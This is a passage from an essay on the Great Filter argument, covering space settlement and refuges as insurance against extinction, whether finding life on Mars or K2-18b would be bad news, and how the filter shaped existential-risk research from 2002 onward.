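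A settlement that depends on Earth for spare parts or medicine doesn't count as a second one, because its people would die soon after those on Earth. The risk of extinction would still be 14.5 percent, however many people had moved.

### Refuges on Earth

Hanson had used the filter argument in 1998 to recommend projects like Biosphere 2, but he later made a case for refuges from the record of disasters on Earth. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a draft of his chapter for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used a power law, in which the chance that a disaster's severity S exceeds some level s is

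P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

For deaths in war, Hanson took α to be 0.41. A war ten times as deadly is then only about 2.6 times as rare, so most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars. He warned that nobody knows whether the pattern holds at such extremes. If it does, and if people vary a lot in their ability to survive, some disasters might leave close to the minimum number of people humanity needs to recover. A small, well-stocked sanctuary could then determine whether it did.

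Hanson put that minimum at a hundred people living near one another, since groups of about seventy seem to have colonized Polynesia and the New World. The hundred people could live as hunter-gatherers until their numbers and skills allowed them to farm. He thought their descendants could regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

Jason Matheny, a researcher on extinction risks, accepted that colonizing space could reduce the risk of extinction, because species with a wide range tend to survive better. He made this point, citing Gott and Leslie among others, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What analysis has been done of space colonization as a cause*. But *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny 2007) also suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective. Matheny knew of no such refuge that was self-sufficient, remote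 and permanently occupied.

Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more doubtful. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, described building a refuge as a bet on three things. A global catastrophe must occur, the people in the refuge must survive it, and they must then be able to help civilization recover when people outside could not. He found that most of the proposed catastrophes fail one of the last two conditions:

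- Runaway AI, an alien invasion or a strangelet disaster would probably kill the people in the refuge too.
- Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave so many survivors elsewhere that the refuge would make no difference.
- Climate change or a nearby supernova would do lasting damage to the environment that people would face when they came out.

Beckstead also noted that many people already have something like a refuge. Switzerland has enough shelter space for its whole population. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than a hundred and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples know how to survive without modern technology. For a refuge to hold the only survivors, a catastrophe would have to kill all of these people and spare the refuge. The only plausible candidates he could think of were a disease engineered to kill everyone and a cobalt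 bomb built for the same purpose. He thought refuges might do more good after a global food crisis or a social collapse, when isolated and well-coordinated people could be valuable.

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) includes isolation among the qualities of a successful refuge, but isolation doesn't always require a remote site. TerraDaily's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (2022) describes a later analysis in which China and Western Australia, both large, ordinary places where people already lived, served as refuges during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic.

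By Beckstead's conditions, a Mars colony's one clear advantage over a bunker is that it could survive a disaster that destroyed the whole Earth, such as a strangelet accident. A bunker might do as well in a pandemic or a nuclear winter, and would probably be much cheaper.

Founding the colony would also be harder than Gott estimated. He planned to start with eight people, each with 50 tons of equipment and supplies. Crew transports and emergency return vehicles added 101 tons, for a total of 501. He estimated that a planned American rocket could deliver 1,808 tons to Mars over 34 years. If Hanson's minimum of a hundred people applied on Mars, their equipment and supplies alone would weigh 5,000 tons, nearly three times what the rocket could deliver in that time.

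Gott would reply that the colony could grow. With frozen eggs and sperm for genetic variety and four children per couple, he expected eight people to become 8,000 in 300 years, and at that rate they would pass a hundred in a little over a century. But Hanson's survivors could fall back on hunting and gathering, while people on Mars would need working machinery to breathe. Hanson also observed that a modern economy depends on many specialized systems, and that the prolonged failure of any one can bring down the rest. Eight people, or even a hundred, seem far too few to maintain all the systems that would keep a colony alive.

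### What the silence adds

Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, used both the insurance argument and the filter argument in a 2014 interview with Ross Andersen for the magazine *Aeon*. The Frailest Thing (2014), a blog on technology and culture, reproduces long extracts. Musk called the case for settling other planets humanitarian, since poverty and disease would no longer matter if humanity were extinct. This insurance argument doesn't depend on whether other intelligent life exists.

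When the conversation turned to the absence of alien life, Musk suggested that we might be living in a simulation, or in a laboratory that some advanced civilization was watching. He then said that something bad must happen to civilizations at about our level of technology, and that there could be many dead civilizations that never left their planets. He later spoke on Lex Fridman's podcast of one-world civilizations that had destroyed themselves, according to International Business Times.

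If civilizations died out before settling other planets, that doesn't show that staying on one planet killed them. Any civilization that dies early dies on one planet, whatever the cause. Settling elsewhere would have saved these civilizations only if they could have done it in time and if the hazard would have spared the settlements.

If the filter lies ahead of us, the lack of visible civilizations makes this hard to believe. Take the earlier example, in which ten billion civilizations have reached humanity's level. Suppose that only one in a thousand founded a self-sufficient settlement in time, that these settlements protected them, and that half of the survivors later spread across their galaxies. There would be five million expanding civilizations, but astronomers see none. If so many civilizations have existed, either almost none of them settled another world in time or settlement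 didn't save those that did.

If the hazard comes before settlement, there is a reason to settle space quickly. Hanson thought that a war devastating enough to be part of the filter would probably have to happen before people dispersed across the solar system, unless it could destroy the sun. A settlement would help against a hazard that comes this early, but nearly every earlier civilization would have failed to build one in time, including any that foresaw the danger. Carl Shulman has raised a similar objection to any plan for avoiding the filter. If the hazard also destroys settlements, settling sooner achieves nothing. If self-sufficient settlements are much harder to build than they look, that would help explain the silence but also make settlement a poor way to protect humanity.

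The filter argument makes the need for protection against extinction look greater, but it also gives reasons to doubt that space settlement would provide it. The case for settlement as insurance avoids this problem if the hard steps are in the past. Humanity would then face only ordinary hazards, which need not affect every civilization, and a second settlement could remove much of the risk from hazards that strike one planet at a time.

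### Dangers that settlement could create

The calculation above assumed that adding a settlement leaves the common-cause hazard unchanged. The political scientist Daniel Deudney disputes this in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*. A society able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Distant settlements would develop their own interests and might use asteroids as weapons in a war with Earth. Deudney concludes that large-scale expansion into space would make extinction more likely, and that humanity should give up plans to colonize.

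In the insurance model, a second settlement would do more harm than good only if it raised the common-cause hazard from 5 percent to more than about 13.6 percent, but for a third settlement the threshold is just 5.9 percent. On these figures, Deudney's objection is much stronger against building many settlements than against building one. A small colony with no heavy industry would pose little threat to Earth, although it would be less likely to survive alone.

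The philosopher Émile Torres makes a broader objection, arguing that space settlement would lead to lasting fear and conflict, with enormous suffering. Settlers in different environments, some of whom would alter their own biology, would become many species with their own political and religious traditions, and they would live too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Torres draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described life without a government as a state of war.

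Defenders of settlement deny that war is the likely result. Species can differ without wanting to fight, and the distances that make government difficult also make conquest slow and expensive. These replies are reasonable, but like Torres's prediction, they rest on guesses about beings that don't exist yet. Pointing out that someone would survive the wars is a weaker reply, because Torres is concerned with suffering as well as extinction.

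The Great Silence does not support Torres's prediction, since a galaxy full of warring species would be just as visible as a peaceful one. Deudney's fear fits the silence better, because a war between Earth and its first settlements could end a civilization before anyone outside its solar system noticed it.

### How advocates argue now

Musk still presents Mars mainly as insurance. *'Eventually, all life on Earth will be destroyed by the sun'*, an article on Space.com, quotes him telling the Fox News host Jesse Watters that Mars was "life insurance for life collectively". The threat he discussed was the brightening of the sun, which, according to the article, will boil away the oceans in a few hundred million years. That is a good reason to leave Earth eventually, but it hardly matters whether people leave this century or 100,000 years from now.

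The urgency comes from nearer dangers. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, according to the Deccan Herald, Musk described a race to make Mars self-sufficient before a nuclear war, a meteor or a slow decline ended the attempt. His worry about decline resembles Gott's fear that people will lose the ability to travel in space before they have settled anywhere beyond Earth.

*The Economist* had earlier called Musk's fear of extinction on Earth misplaced, and Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, questioned the magazine's reasoning. Scientific American's *Why Elon Musk's 'Fork in the Road' Is Really a Dead End* criticizes a different part of his case. In one year, Musk had cited the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by energy use, more than a dozen times on X, often as a measure of humanity's progress. The article objects to treating this thought experiment as a plan. Using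 more energy is also a different goal from surviving, and a small refuge would do almost nothing to move humanity up the scale.

Musk still cites the silence of the sky in his case for Mars, but he often draws a different lesson from it. In May 2024, he repeatedly brought up the Fermi paradox and remarked that SpaceX had roughly 6,000 satellites in orbit and had never had to steer one around a UFO (Fortune, 2024). At Davos in January 2026, he again combined the paradox with the case for Mars and suggested that humans may be the only intelligent life (Fortune, 2026).

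If humans are alone because intelligence almost never evolves, their extinction would be a greater loss, since no other intelligent life would remain, but the silence would not be evidence that extinction is likely. Musk, by contrast, told Andersen in 2014 that he took the silence as a sign that civilizations like ours tend to die. Advocates of space settlement can therefore cite a past filter as a reason to protect humanity without implying that every earlier attempt at settlement failed. Their position would be harder to maintain if explorers found that life had begun independently on Mars.

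## Why life on Mars would count as bad news

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom hoped that space probes would find Mars sterile. He wrote that fossil bacteria or algae would be bad news for humanity, and that something like a trilobite would be very bad news. A vertebrate-like fossil, he wrote, would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

The argument assumes that the filter is enormous and that its total size is fixed. Because of the observation selection effect, life on Earth is poor evidence of how easily life begins. Evidence from Mars avoids this bias, since humanity would exist whether or not anything had ever lived there. Bostrom argued that if life had begun separately on two planets around the same star, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy. The difficulty of starting life could not then explain why the galaxy looks empty, so some other step would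 have to be harder than it seems. That step might be in humanity's past or its future.

More complex fossils would rule out more past evolutionary steps as the Great Filter. Martian microbes would leave the evolution of complex cells as a candidate. Bostrom thought it an excellent one, since complex cells seem to have evolved only once and took about 1.8 billion years to develop from simple ones. A Martian vertebrate would rule out both complex cells and multicellular life, leaving few past candidates except the evolution of intelligence.

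### How far the probability moves

Bayes' rule shows how much such a discovery should change someone's mind. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent probability to a filter at the origin of life, 15 percent to one at a later step that humanity has already passed, and 5 percent to one still ahead. To update, they multiply each probability by the chance of the discovery if that hypothesis were true, then scale the results to add up to 100 percent.

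If the origin of life were the filter, independent life on Mars would be nearly impossible, because something that happens on one planet in 10^22 would not happen twice around one star. If the filter came later, it would have no bearing on whether microbes had appeared on Mars, so the discovery would be equally likely whether the filter was past or future. The 80 percent therefore falls to almost nothing. The other two probabilities keep their ratio of three to one and become 75 and 25 percent. With L for the starting probability of a later past filter and F for that of a future filter, the new probability of a future filter is

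F / (L + F)

Different starting figures give very different results:

| Filter at the origin of life | Filter at a later past step | Filter ahead | Filter ahead, after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| 80% | 19% | 1% | 5% |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 75% |
| 40% | 45% | 15% | 25% |
| 10% | 85% | 5% | 5.6% |

The final probability of a future filter depends on how probable it seemed beforehand compared with a past filter after the origin of life. The probability initially given to a filter at the origin of life affects only the size of the increase. A future filter becomes five times as probable for someone who gave an origin-of-life filter 80 percent, but only about a ninth more probable for someone who gave it 10 percent. Someone who was already convinced that complex cells or intelligence almost never evolve could take the news of Martian microbes fairly calmly. Biologists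 disagree about how hard those steps were.

Complex fossils would be worse news than microbes. If the 15 percent in the first row is divided into 8 for complex cells, 4 for many-celled organisms and 3 for intelligence, fossils of complex cells would raise the probability of a future filter from 25 percent, the figure for microbes, to about 42 percent. Fossil animals would raise it to about 63 percent. The *great filter* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about existential risk, states that complex life on a nearby planet would almost certainly place the filter at a later stage. That is right, but the later stage could be the evolution of intelligence, which humanity has already passed.

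A sterile Mars would be much weaker evidence in the other direction. Suppose explorers had an even chance of finding independent life on Mars if life begins easily. Finding none would lower the probability of a future filter from 5 percent to about 2.8 percent. If they had only a one in ten chance, perhaps because the traces had disappeared, finding none would lower it to 4.6 percent. Bostrom claimed only that a barren Mars would give "some grounds for hope".

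These examples put the whole filter at a single step, but Bostrom accepted that hard steps could lie both behind humanity and ahead of it. The news would then still be bad, but much less so than his newspaper cover suggests. In Hanson's even split over eleven steps, Martian microbes would show that one step was easy, so each of the other ten would need a factor of about 158 instead of 100. Humanity's chance of getting through the last step would fall from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent.

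### When the discovery would count

Life on Mars would matter to the argument only if it had begun independently. Impacts knock rocks off planets, and some Martian rocks have landed on Earth, so microbes may have travelled the same way. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that if life began on one of the two planets and spread to the other, the discovery would reveal little about how easily life begins. Martian life would need to differ enough from ours to suggest a separate origin. Even then, it would be weaker evidence that life begins easily if the young Earth and Mars had shared some special environment that other planets lack.

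Hanson thought that life from outside the solar system could even be encouraging. It would have had perhaps ten billion years to get through hard steps before it arrived here, which leaves room for a larger past filter. But if life spreads that widely, the next step could happen in many more places, so it would have to be correspondingly less likely in each of them to account for the same silence.

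To count as bad news, the discovery must also involve a step that people had good reason to think was hard. Bostrom looked for steps that happened only once on Earth and took a very long time after the conditions for them were in place. Flight, sight and limbs fail this test because each evolved several times. A Martian fossil with eyes would be alarming because it was a complex animal, and the eyes would add little to the concern.

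The origin of life is a serious candidate for the Great Filter because it may have happened only once, and several hundred million years passed between the formation of the Earth and the first known life. Nobody has seen life begin from nonliving matter, and Bostrom noted that laboratory experiments imitating the Earth's early atmosphere had produced little more than simple amino acids.

### Signs of more advanced life

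If microbes are bad news because they suggest that the steps leading to us were easy, a civilization more advanced than ours might seem to be good news. Felton (2020) drew this conclusion from Bostrom's essay in *Finding Life On Mars Would Be The "Worst News Ever"*, an article for the popular site IFLScience. The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar case about UFOs in Vox. He thought they were very unlikely to be alien probes, but if they were, at least one civilization would have survived far beyond humanity's stage.

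Hanson disagreed in 2021. He argued that a few probes are not a huge, visible civilization, so finding them would leave the total filter as large as before. It would also show that civilizations can reach the level of the probes' builders, so the hard step would have to come between that level and huge expansion, entirely ahead of humanity. Hanson added that aliens who had come here would probably be part of the filter, because they would be likely to stop humanity from becoming large and visible.

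Matthews cared about survival, whereas Hanson cared about expansion. The existence of an old alien civilization would be evidence that survival is possible, but if it had lasted a million years without spreading, that would suggest that expansion is difficult or that something prevents it. The same sighting could therefore be good news about survival and bad news about expansion, unless the aliens were dangerous.

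Hanson concluded that astronomers' only good news would be finding a huge civilization they had failed to recognize, because that would imply a smaller total filter. Even looking farther and finding only a dead universe would be bad news, because it would imply a larger one. This is consistent with his 1998 view that continued failure to detect radio signals would be good news, because the searches test different things. A lack of signals suggests that few civilizations reach our level, which implies a larger past filter, while a lack of rebuilt galaxies implies a larger total filter without showing where the extra difficulty lies.

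Under Bayes' rule, however, not every possible observation can be bad news. If almost everything astronomers might see would slightly lower the estimate of humanity's prospects, then finding a huge civilization would have to raise it enough to offset the rest.

### A meteorite from Antarctica

In 1996 a team led by NASA's David McKay reported possible traces of ancient life in ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica in 1984. The team cited organic molecules, grains of carbonate, tiny magnetic crystals and shapes that resembled very small bacteria.

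Hanson discussed this report in the 1998 version of his essay and drew the filter conclusion from it conditionally. If the life was real and had begun independently, he wrote, the steps from dead matter to single cells must be fairly easy, and "Future optimism would then have to be based on other past steps." He thought evidence from Mars might soon settle how easy the earliest steps were.

The Martian meteorite ALH84001 has not settled whether Mars once had life. Later researchers found that geological processes could explain some of the supposed signs of life, and scientists now cite the meteorite as a reason for caution, according to Antena 3's *NASA crede că are deja o dovadă cu bioamprentă*, a Romanian report based on CNN's coverage. Even stronger evidence would have left open whether life on Mars arose independently of life on Earth, because life might have travelled between the planets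 on meteorites like this one.

### A gas on K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet about 2.6 times as wide as Earth and 8.6 times as massive, orbiting a star roughly 120 light-years away. When it passes in front of the star, gases in its atmosphere absorb particular wavelengths of starlight, and astronomers try to identify the gases from the wavelengths absorbed. For *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues observed one such passage in the mid-infrared with the James Webb Space Telescope. They reported evidence of dimethyl sulfide, the related gas dimethyl disulfide, or both. On Earth, nearly all dimethyl sulfide comes from living things, mainly in the sea.

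The team put the significance at three sigma. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, also express it as a Bayes factor of about 20, meaning the data were about 20 times as probable under a model that included these gases as under one that left them out. But that comparison isn't evidence against a model with some other gas. Luis Welbanks of Arizona State University and his colleagues tried more than 90 alternatives, most of them containing some hydrocarbon, according to Universe Today's *How the Evidence for Alien Life on K2-18 b Evaporated*. Almost all fit the data at least as well as dimethyl sulfide, and propyne, a simple hydrocarbon that doesn't require life, fit better.

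*Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) raised a different problem. It combined the new mid-infrared observation with earlier near-infrared ones, and together they implied a much cooler atmosphere than the mid-infrared data alone had. An atmosphere that cool would be too thin to produce such large features in the starlight.

In September 2026, Binet and colleagues tested whether a fault in the telescope could explain the signals. They analyzed ten very different exoplanets in the same way, reasoning that such a fault should produce similar signals for all kinds of planets. They found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two other temperate planets of its type, but on none of the seven that are too hot or too large for life. They concluded that gases probably caused the signals, but that astronomers would need more observations to identify the gases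 and find out whether life had produced them. This is useful evidence against an instrumental fault, though one member of the team had made the original claim. Other researchers still treat the detection as disputed. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) examines whether dimethyl sulfide could form there without life.

If astronomers confirmed life on K2-18b, it would support Bostrom's argument more strongly than Martian microbes would, because it would be more likely to have arisen independently of life on Earth. A rock can easily carry material between neighbouring planets, but is much less likely to have carried living cells across 120 light-years.

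The scientists quoted in India Today's *Indian-origin scientist leads team in strongest evidence yet of possible alien life* did not treat the discovery as a warning. Madhusudhan called it "a revolutionary moment", while others doubted that the planet was habitable. The only one who worried about the future, astrobiologist Joshua Krissansen-Totton, feared that NASA budget cuts would end the search for life. But one news report can't show that nobody drew the filter conclusion.

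### The Sapphire Canyon sample

NASA's Perseverance rover landed in 2021 in Jezero Crater on Mars, where rivers flowed into a lake more than three billion years ago. In July 2024 the rover drilled a sample, named Sapphire Canyon, from a rock covered in pale spots with dark edges. Joel Hurowitz of Stony Brook University and his colleagues described the rock in *Nature* in September 2025 and called the spots a potential biosignature, meaning that life might have produced them.

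Trud's *НАСА обявява невероятно откритие*, a Bulgarian account of the study, reports that the rims of the "leopard spots" are rich in vivianite, an iron phosphate, and their centres contain greigite, an iron sulfide. On Earth, vivianite often forms where microbes alter iron in wet mud, and greigite often forms where other microbes feed on sulfate. The Martian minerals occur alongside organic carbon and seem to have formed at temperatures low enough for life.

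Chemistry without life could still explain all of this. A 2026 study in *Science Advances* confirmed the organic carbon and identified it as large, tangled networks of carbon atoms, but these can also form without organisms, according to SciTechDaily's *Perseverance Finds Organic Carbon Preserved Just Beneath the Martian Surface*. NASA recommends the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale, which requires researchers to exclude contamination and test other explanations before they claim to have found life. The sample is still near the bottom of that scale.

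Evidence this uncertain should move the filter probabilities much less than a confirmed discovery. Suppose rocks like this are twice as likely to turn up on Mars if life begins easily as they are if it almost never begins. With the same starting figures of 80, 15 and 5 percent, the probability of a future filter then rises from 5 to about 8 percent. A confirmed discovery would raise it to 25 percent. The factor of two is invented, and the calculation assumes that any Martian life began independently, which spots in a rock can't establish.

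TVN24's *To może być najcenniejsza próbka z Marsa* reports that Briony Horgan, a scientist on the Perseverance mission, described the samples as the best current chance to learn whether life is common or Earth is unique. Bostrom wanted the same question answered. But Horgan gave it as a reason to bring the samples to Earth, and her reported remarks don't suggest that she would consider it bad news if life were common.

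The rover's instruments can't determine whether life made the spots, and NASA has no definite plan for bringing the sample to a laboratory on Earth. Mars Sample Return, its joint programme with the European Space Agency, was supposed to do this. Antena 3 reported that by the time NASA abandoned the original plan, it had spent about $2.5 billion, the estimated cost had reached about $11 billion and the expected return had slipped to 2040. In July 2026 the agency said it was looking for alternatives. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, has said that either robots or astronauts will fetch the samples. One private proposal would return 30 of them by 2037 for less than $3 billion, according to bb.lv's *Образец с Марса может стать главным научным открытием века* (2026).

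China may return Martian rock first. It plans to launch its Tianwen-3 mission in 2028 and bring samples back in about 2031. The lander can drill up to two metres down, but it will collect samples from a different place, so they may not explain the spots at Jezero.

### Effect on the search for life

NASA's budget proposal for 2026 called for ending Mars Sample Return because the available designs were unaffordable, as Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) reported. Fear of what the samples might reveal was not a reason, and Isaacman has described returning them as potentially the greatest scientific breakthrough in history.

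Bostrom wrote that people should still explore Mars, because even bad news would help them understand the risks they faced. Hanson likewise called evidence of extraterrestrials valuable as well as bad. Anyone persuaded by them would therefore support much the same missions as someone who wanted to find life. This gave space agencies little reason to change their plans and makes the argument's influence on them hard to detect.

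The argument was more visible in popular science. Centauri Dreams (2013), a blog about interstellar exploration, discussed Bostrom's hope that the Curiosity rover would find no life on Mars. Felton's article took its headline from Bostrom's line about the newspaper cover. Both present the argument as a surprising way to interpret a discovery.

In *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020), the astrobiologists Jacob Haqq-Misra, Ravi Kumar Kopparapu and Edward Schwieterman used the filter to argue for searching for signs of technology alongside signs of life. They reasoned that finding common life but no technology would make a future filter more likely, while finding technology on many planets would mean that the hardest step was probably in the past. Hanson would accept the first inference but reject the second, because finding many technological civilizations that had never become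 huge would make the obstacle ahead of humanity look larger.

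## What research agendas and funding show, 2002 to 2026

Existential-risk researchers' choices are a better test of the filter argument's influence than space agencies' missions. The researchers had to choose which hazards to work on and often published their reasons, while people who accept the argument want much the same missions as people who don't.

Research agendas and funding documents could show three kinds of influence. A writer may mention the argument, use it to estimate the size of a risk, or change a priority because of it. A changed priority can redirect years of work and millions of dollars, so it is much better evidence that people acted on the argument than a mention, which takes only a sentence.

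### Bostrom's 2002 survey

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the beginning of existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 survey. If the filter argument shaped the field from the start, its influence should be visible in that survey.

Bostrom described two ways to estimate humanity's chances. The direct way is to list the specific disasters that could happen, give each a probability, and subtract the total from one:

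chance of success = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The probabilities can be added only if each p is the chance that its disaster is the one that ends humanity's prospects. To estimate these probabilities, Bostrom wanted answers to technical questions, such as how much harder it would be to build a worldwide defence against self-replicating nanomachines than to build the machines.

The indirect way of assessing existential risk starts from general facts about the world. Bostrom listed the Fermi paradox first, followed by observation selection effects, the argument that we may be living in a simulation, and biases in how people judge risks. He valued this kind of evidence because it requires few guesses about the details of future technology. His method therefore included the filter argument as a check on the estimate of total risk.

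He concluded that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent. He wrote that the indirect arguments "add important constraints" but that he had no room to explain how, so readers can't tell how much of the 25 percent, if any, came from the lack of evidence for alien civilizations. It was probably not much, given how little he thought we could learn from the filter.

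Bostrom thought that the greatest risks of the next couple of centuries would come from the activities of advanced civilization, because human activity caused the top risks in each of his four categories. The lack of any sign of alien civilizations might have supported this claim, since random natural disasters are unlikely to stop nearly every civilization. But he wrote that "we base this assertion on direct considerations", and left open whether indirect evidence supported it too. To use humanity's survival as evidence about natural disasters, he would have needed to know which other observers to compare us with, and there was no accepted theory for choosing them.

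His recommendations don't mention the filter either. He wanted more research, an international framework for sharing the costs of protection, and a readiness to act pre-emptively as a last resort. He also wanted governments to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, and to support programmes against particular hazards, such as asteroid tracking and disease monitoring. He argued that these measures were needed because people can't learn from an extinction by trial and error, and because each country has too little incentive to pay for safety that benefits everyone. He added that even a 1 percent risk would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake.

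The lack of any sign of aliens did help to lower the priority of one risk on Bostrom's list of existential risks, destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization. He thought an encounter any time soon very unlikely, referred readers to his section on probabilities, and concluded that people could safely leave the problem to future generations. This small change of priority doesn't depend on where the filter lies, because aliens are less likely to arrive soon if astronomers see none nearby.

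### A book and a survey from 2008

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and he and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Beard and Torres note that its three main sections cover risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts, and they call this sorting of risks by cause the "etiological approach". Researchers using this approach trace the steps from a trigger to a catastrophe, for example from nuclear war through burning cities and soot in the upper atmosphere to famine, and then look for a step where the sequence could be interrupted.

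The Great Filter fits this arrangement badly because it isn't a particular cause of disaster. Ćirković discussed the Fermi paradox in a background chapter on observation selection effects, so the editors clearly thought it relevant. Hanson introduced the filter argument, but his chapter, written for specialists in catastrophe, did not rely on it. He instead used the sizes of past disasters to argue for refuges.

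The institute also surveyed participants at its 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19 percent. They gave 5 percent each to superintelligent AI and to weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, and 2 percent to an engineered pandemic. The questions named particular hazards, which encouraged people to think about causes. But we can't tell from the numbers why people chose them, and someone worried about a future filter could have given higher estimates because of it.

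### What the institute's staff discussed and what they worked on

The filter was a topic of conversation at Oxford. Andersen, the journalist who later interviewed Musk, spent a week with Bostrom in December 2012 for a report in *Aeon*. Hanson was a research associate of Bostrom's institute by then. Over dinner, Bostrom repeated his hope that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. He cared less about what the filter was than about whether it lay ahead. A future filter might be a danger that nobody could foresee, or one that would destroy humanity even if people foresaw it.

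Andersen made this "cosmic omen" a main theme of his report, but he recorded different reasons for the researchers' work. The risks that worried Bostrom most came from new technologies, because humanity had no record of surviving them. Early in 2012, Bostrom had begun a book about near-term existential risks. Its chapter on artificial intelligence grew so long that he moved it to a separate document and worked on that first.

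Daniel Dewey came to the institute by a similar route. While a software engineer at Google, he wrote a paper on how intelligent agents might acquire their motivations and sent it to Bostrom unsolicited. The institute hired him a year later. He told Andersen that a powerful machine could destroy humanity while pursuing almost any strong goal, for instance by dismantling the Earth to build solar panels. When Andersen asked whether AI was the biggest risk, Dewey called this "a hypothesis we are holding lightly". His explanation of the danger concerned machines and their goals, and did not depend on whether other civilizations are visible in the galaxy.

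Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, was dividing his work between existential risk and global poverty. He had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. He was trying to decide whether people alive now had a stronger claim on his efforts than the trillions who might live later. He told Andersen that he found it "increasingly plausible" that existential risk was the biggest moral issue. This reasoning depends on how many people could live in the future, and Andersen doesn't report Ord citing the silence as a reason to change his priorities.

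One journalist's visit can't establish what everyone at the institute believed, and Andersen was looking for a good story. But if his account is representative, the filter affected how the staff talked about humanity's prospects more than how they chose their projects.

The Future of Humanity Institute dated Andersen's essay to 25 February 2013, the same month that *Global Policy* published a new paper by Bostrom. In a notice on its website, the institute called the essay "very popular" and said it had drawn links and commentary from elsewhere. The essay presented the filter as a reason to worry about extinction, but Bostrom's paper made a different case.

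### The case from the size of the future

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reported that people who had examined the question typically estimated the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent. He admitted that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgment. He thought natural disasters were unlikely to destroy humanity within a hundred years, because people had survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. Humanity had no such record of surviving new technologies, and the specific scenarios he considered suggested that these technologies posed most of the danger.

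But he thought that the strongest reason for concern might be the value of what humanity could lose. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10^16 people could still live normal lifespans. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 10^8 lives on average:

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

This is a hundred times a million lives, for a change in probability far too small for anyone to measure.

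The filter argument adds little for someone who accepts the calculation, because the calculation already gives them an enormous reason to act. That reason depends on how far people can lower the risk, and it holds whether the total risk is 1 percent or 25 percent. A higher total could still matter, since a large risk may offer more opportunities to reduce it.

Bostrom also gave much larger figures for a future beyond Earth. He estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or 10^54 years of experience for minds running on computers. A strong future filter would reduce the expected benefit of lowering risk, because it would mean that almost no civilization like ours achieves such a future. If humanity's chance were one in ten billion, the expected 10^54 years would fall to 10^44. That is still vast, so the case for reducing risk would survive.

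Later in the paper, in an early version of the urn comparison that he developed in 2019, Bostrom came close to describing a future filter. He suggested that gaining certain technologies before acquiring enough insight and coordination might invariably doom a civilization. But he supported the idea with the example of nuclear weapons, not with the lack of evidence for alien civilizations.

### Three waves of research

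Beard and Torres divide existential-risk research up to 2020 into three overlapping "waves":

| Wave | Main outlook | Characteristic methods |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 2002 | Transhumanism, which favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, and a form of utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being | Tracing hazards from their causes; the doomsday and simulation arguments |
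| Second, after about 2009 | Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations | Calculating expected value; expert surveys, simple models and explicit best guesses |
| Third, from about 2014 | A wider range of ethical views, with less interest in maximizing future value | Studying how hazards, vulnerabilities and complex systems interact |

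They don't claim that each wave replaced the last, and many researchers have belonged to more than one. They count themselves in the third wave, so they write about the first two partly as critics.

Beard and Torres mention neither the Great Filter nor the Fermi paradox. They mention Hanson, but as a founder of the blog Overcoming Bias. The filter argument would fit most naturally in the first wave, alongside the doomsday argument. Bostrom grouped the two in 2002, calling the argument from the Fermi paradox a possibly more successful example of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we are here to observe anything.

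A short history has to leave things out, and they may have thought the two anthropic arguments they discuss were enough as examples. But they were describing the ideas that formed their own field, and they included Lord Byron's worries about comets. If they had thought the filter was one of the main reasons the field exists, they would probably have mentioned it.

According to Beard and Torres, second-wave researchers wanted people to state their beliefs as probabilities and revise them with evidence, and even very limited evidence seemed preferable to "more purely rationalist considerations such as the doomsday argument". This remark only partly applies to the filter. The absence of visible civilizations is an observation, and researchers can use it to update probabilities with Bayes' rule, as in the calculations about Martian life. But estimating the probability of human extinction from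 this observation also requires guessing how hard the past steps were. Researchers who wanted evidence-based estimates would have had some reason to prefer data on pandemics or asteroids.

Beard and Torres cite Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* as an example of an author presenting evidence and then giving his own best guess. Ord estimated the risk from each hazard separately and did not base those estimates on the filter. He did discuss the possibility that humanity is alone, but as a reason why its survival might have cosmic significance. Musk later drew much the same lesson from the silence of the universe.

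### How researchers chose their problems

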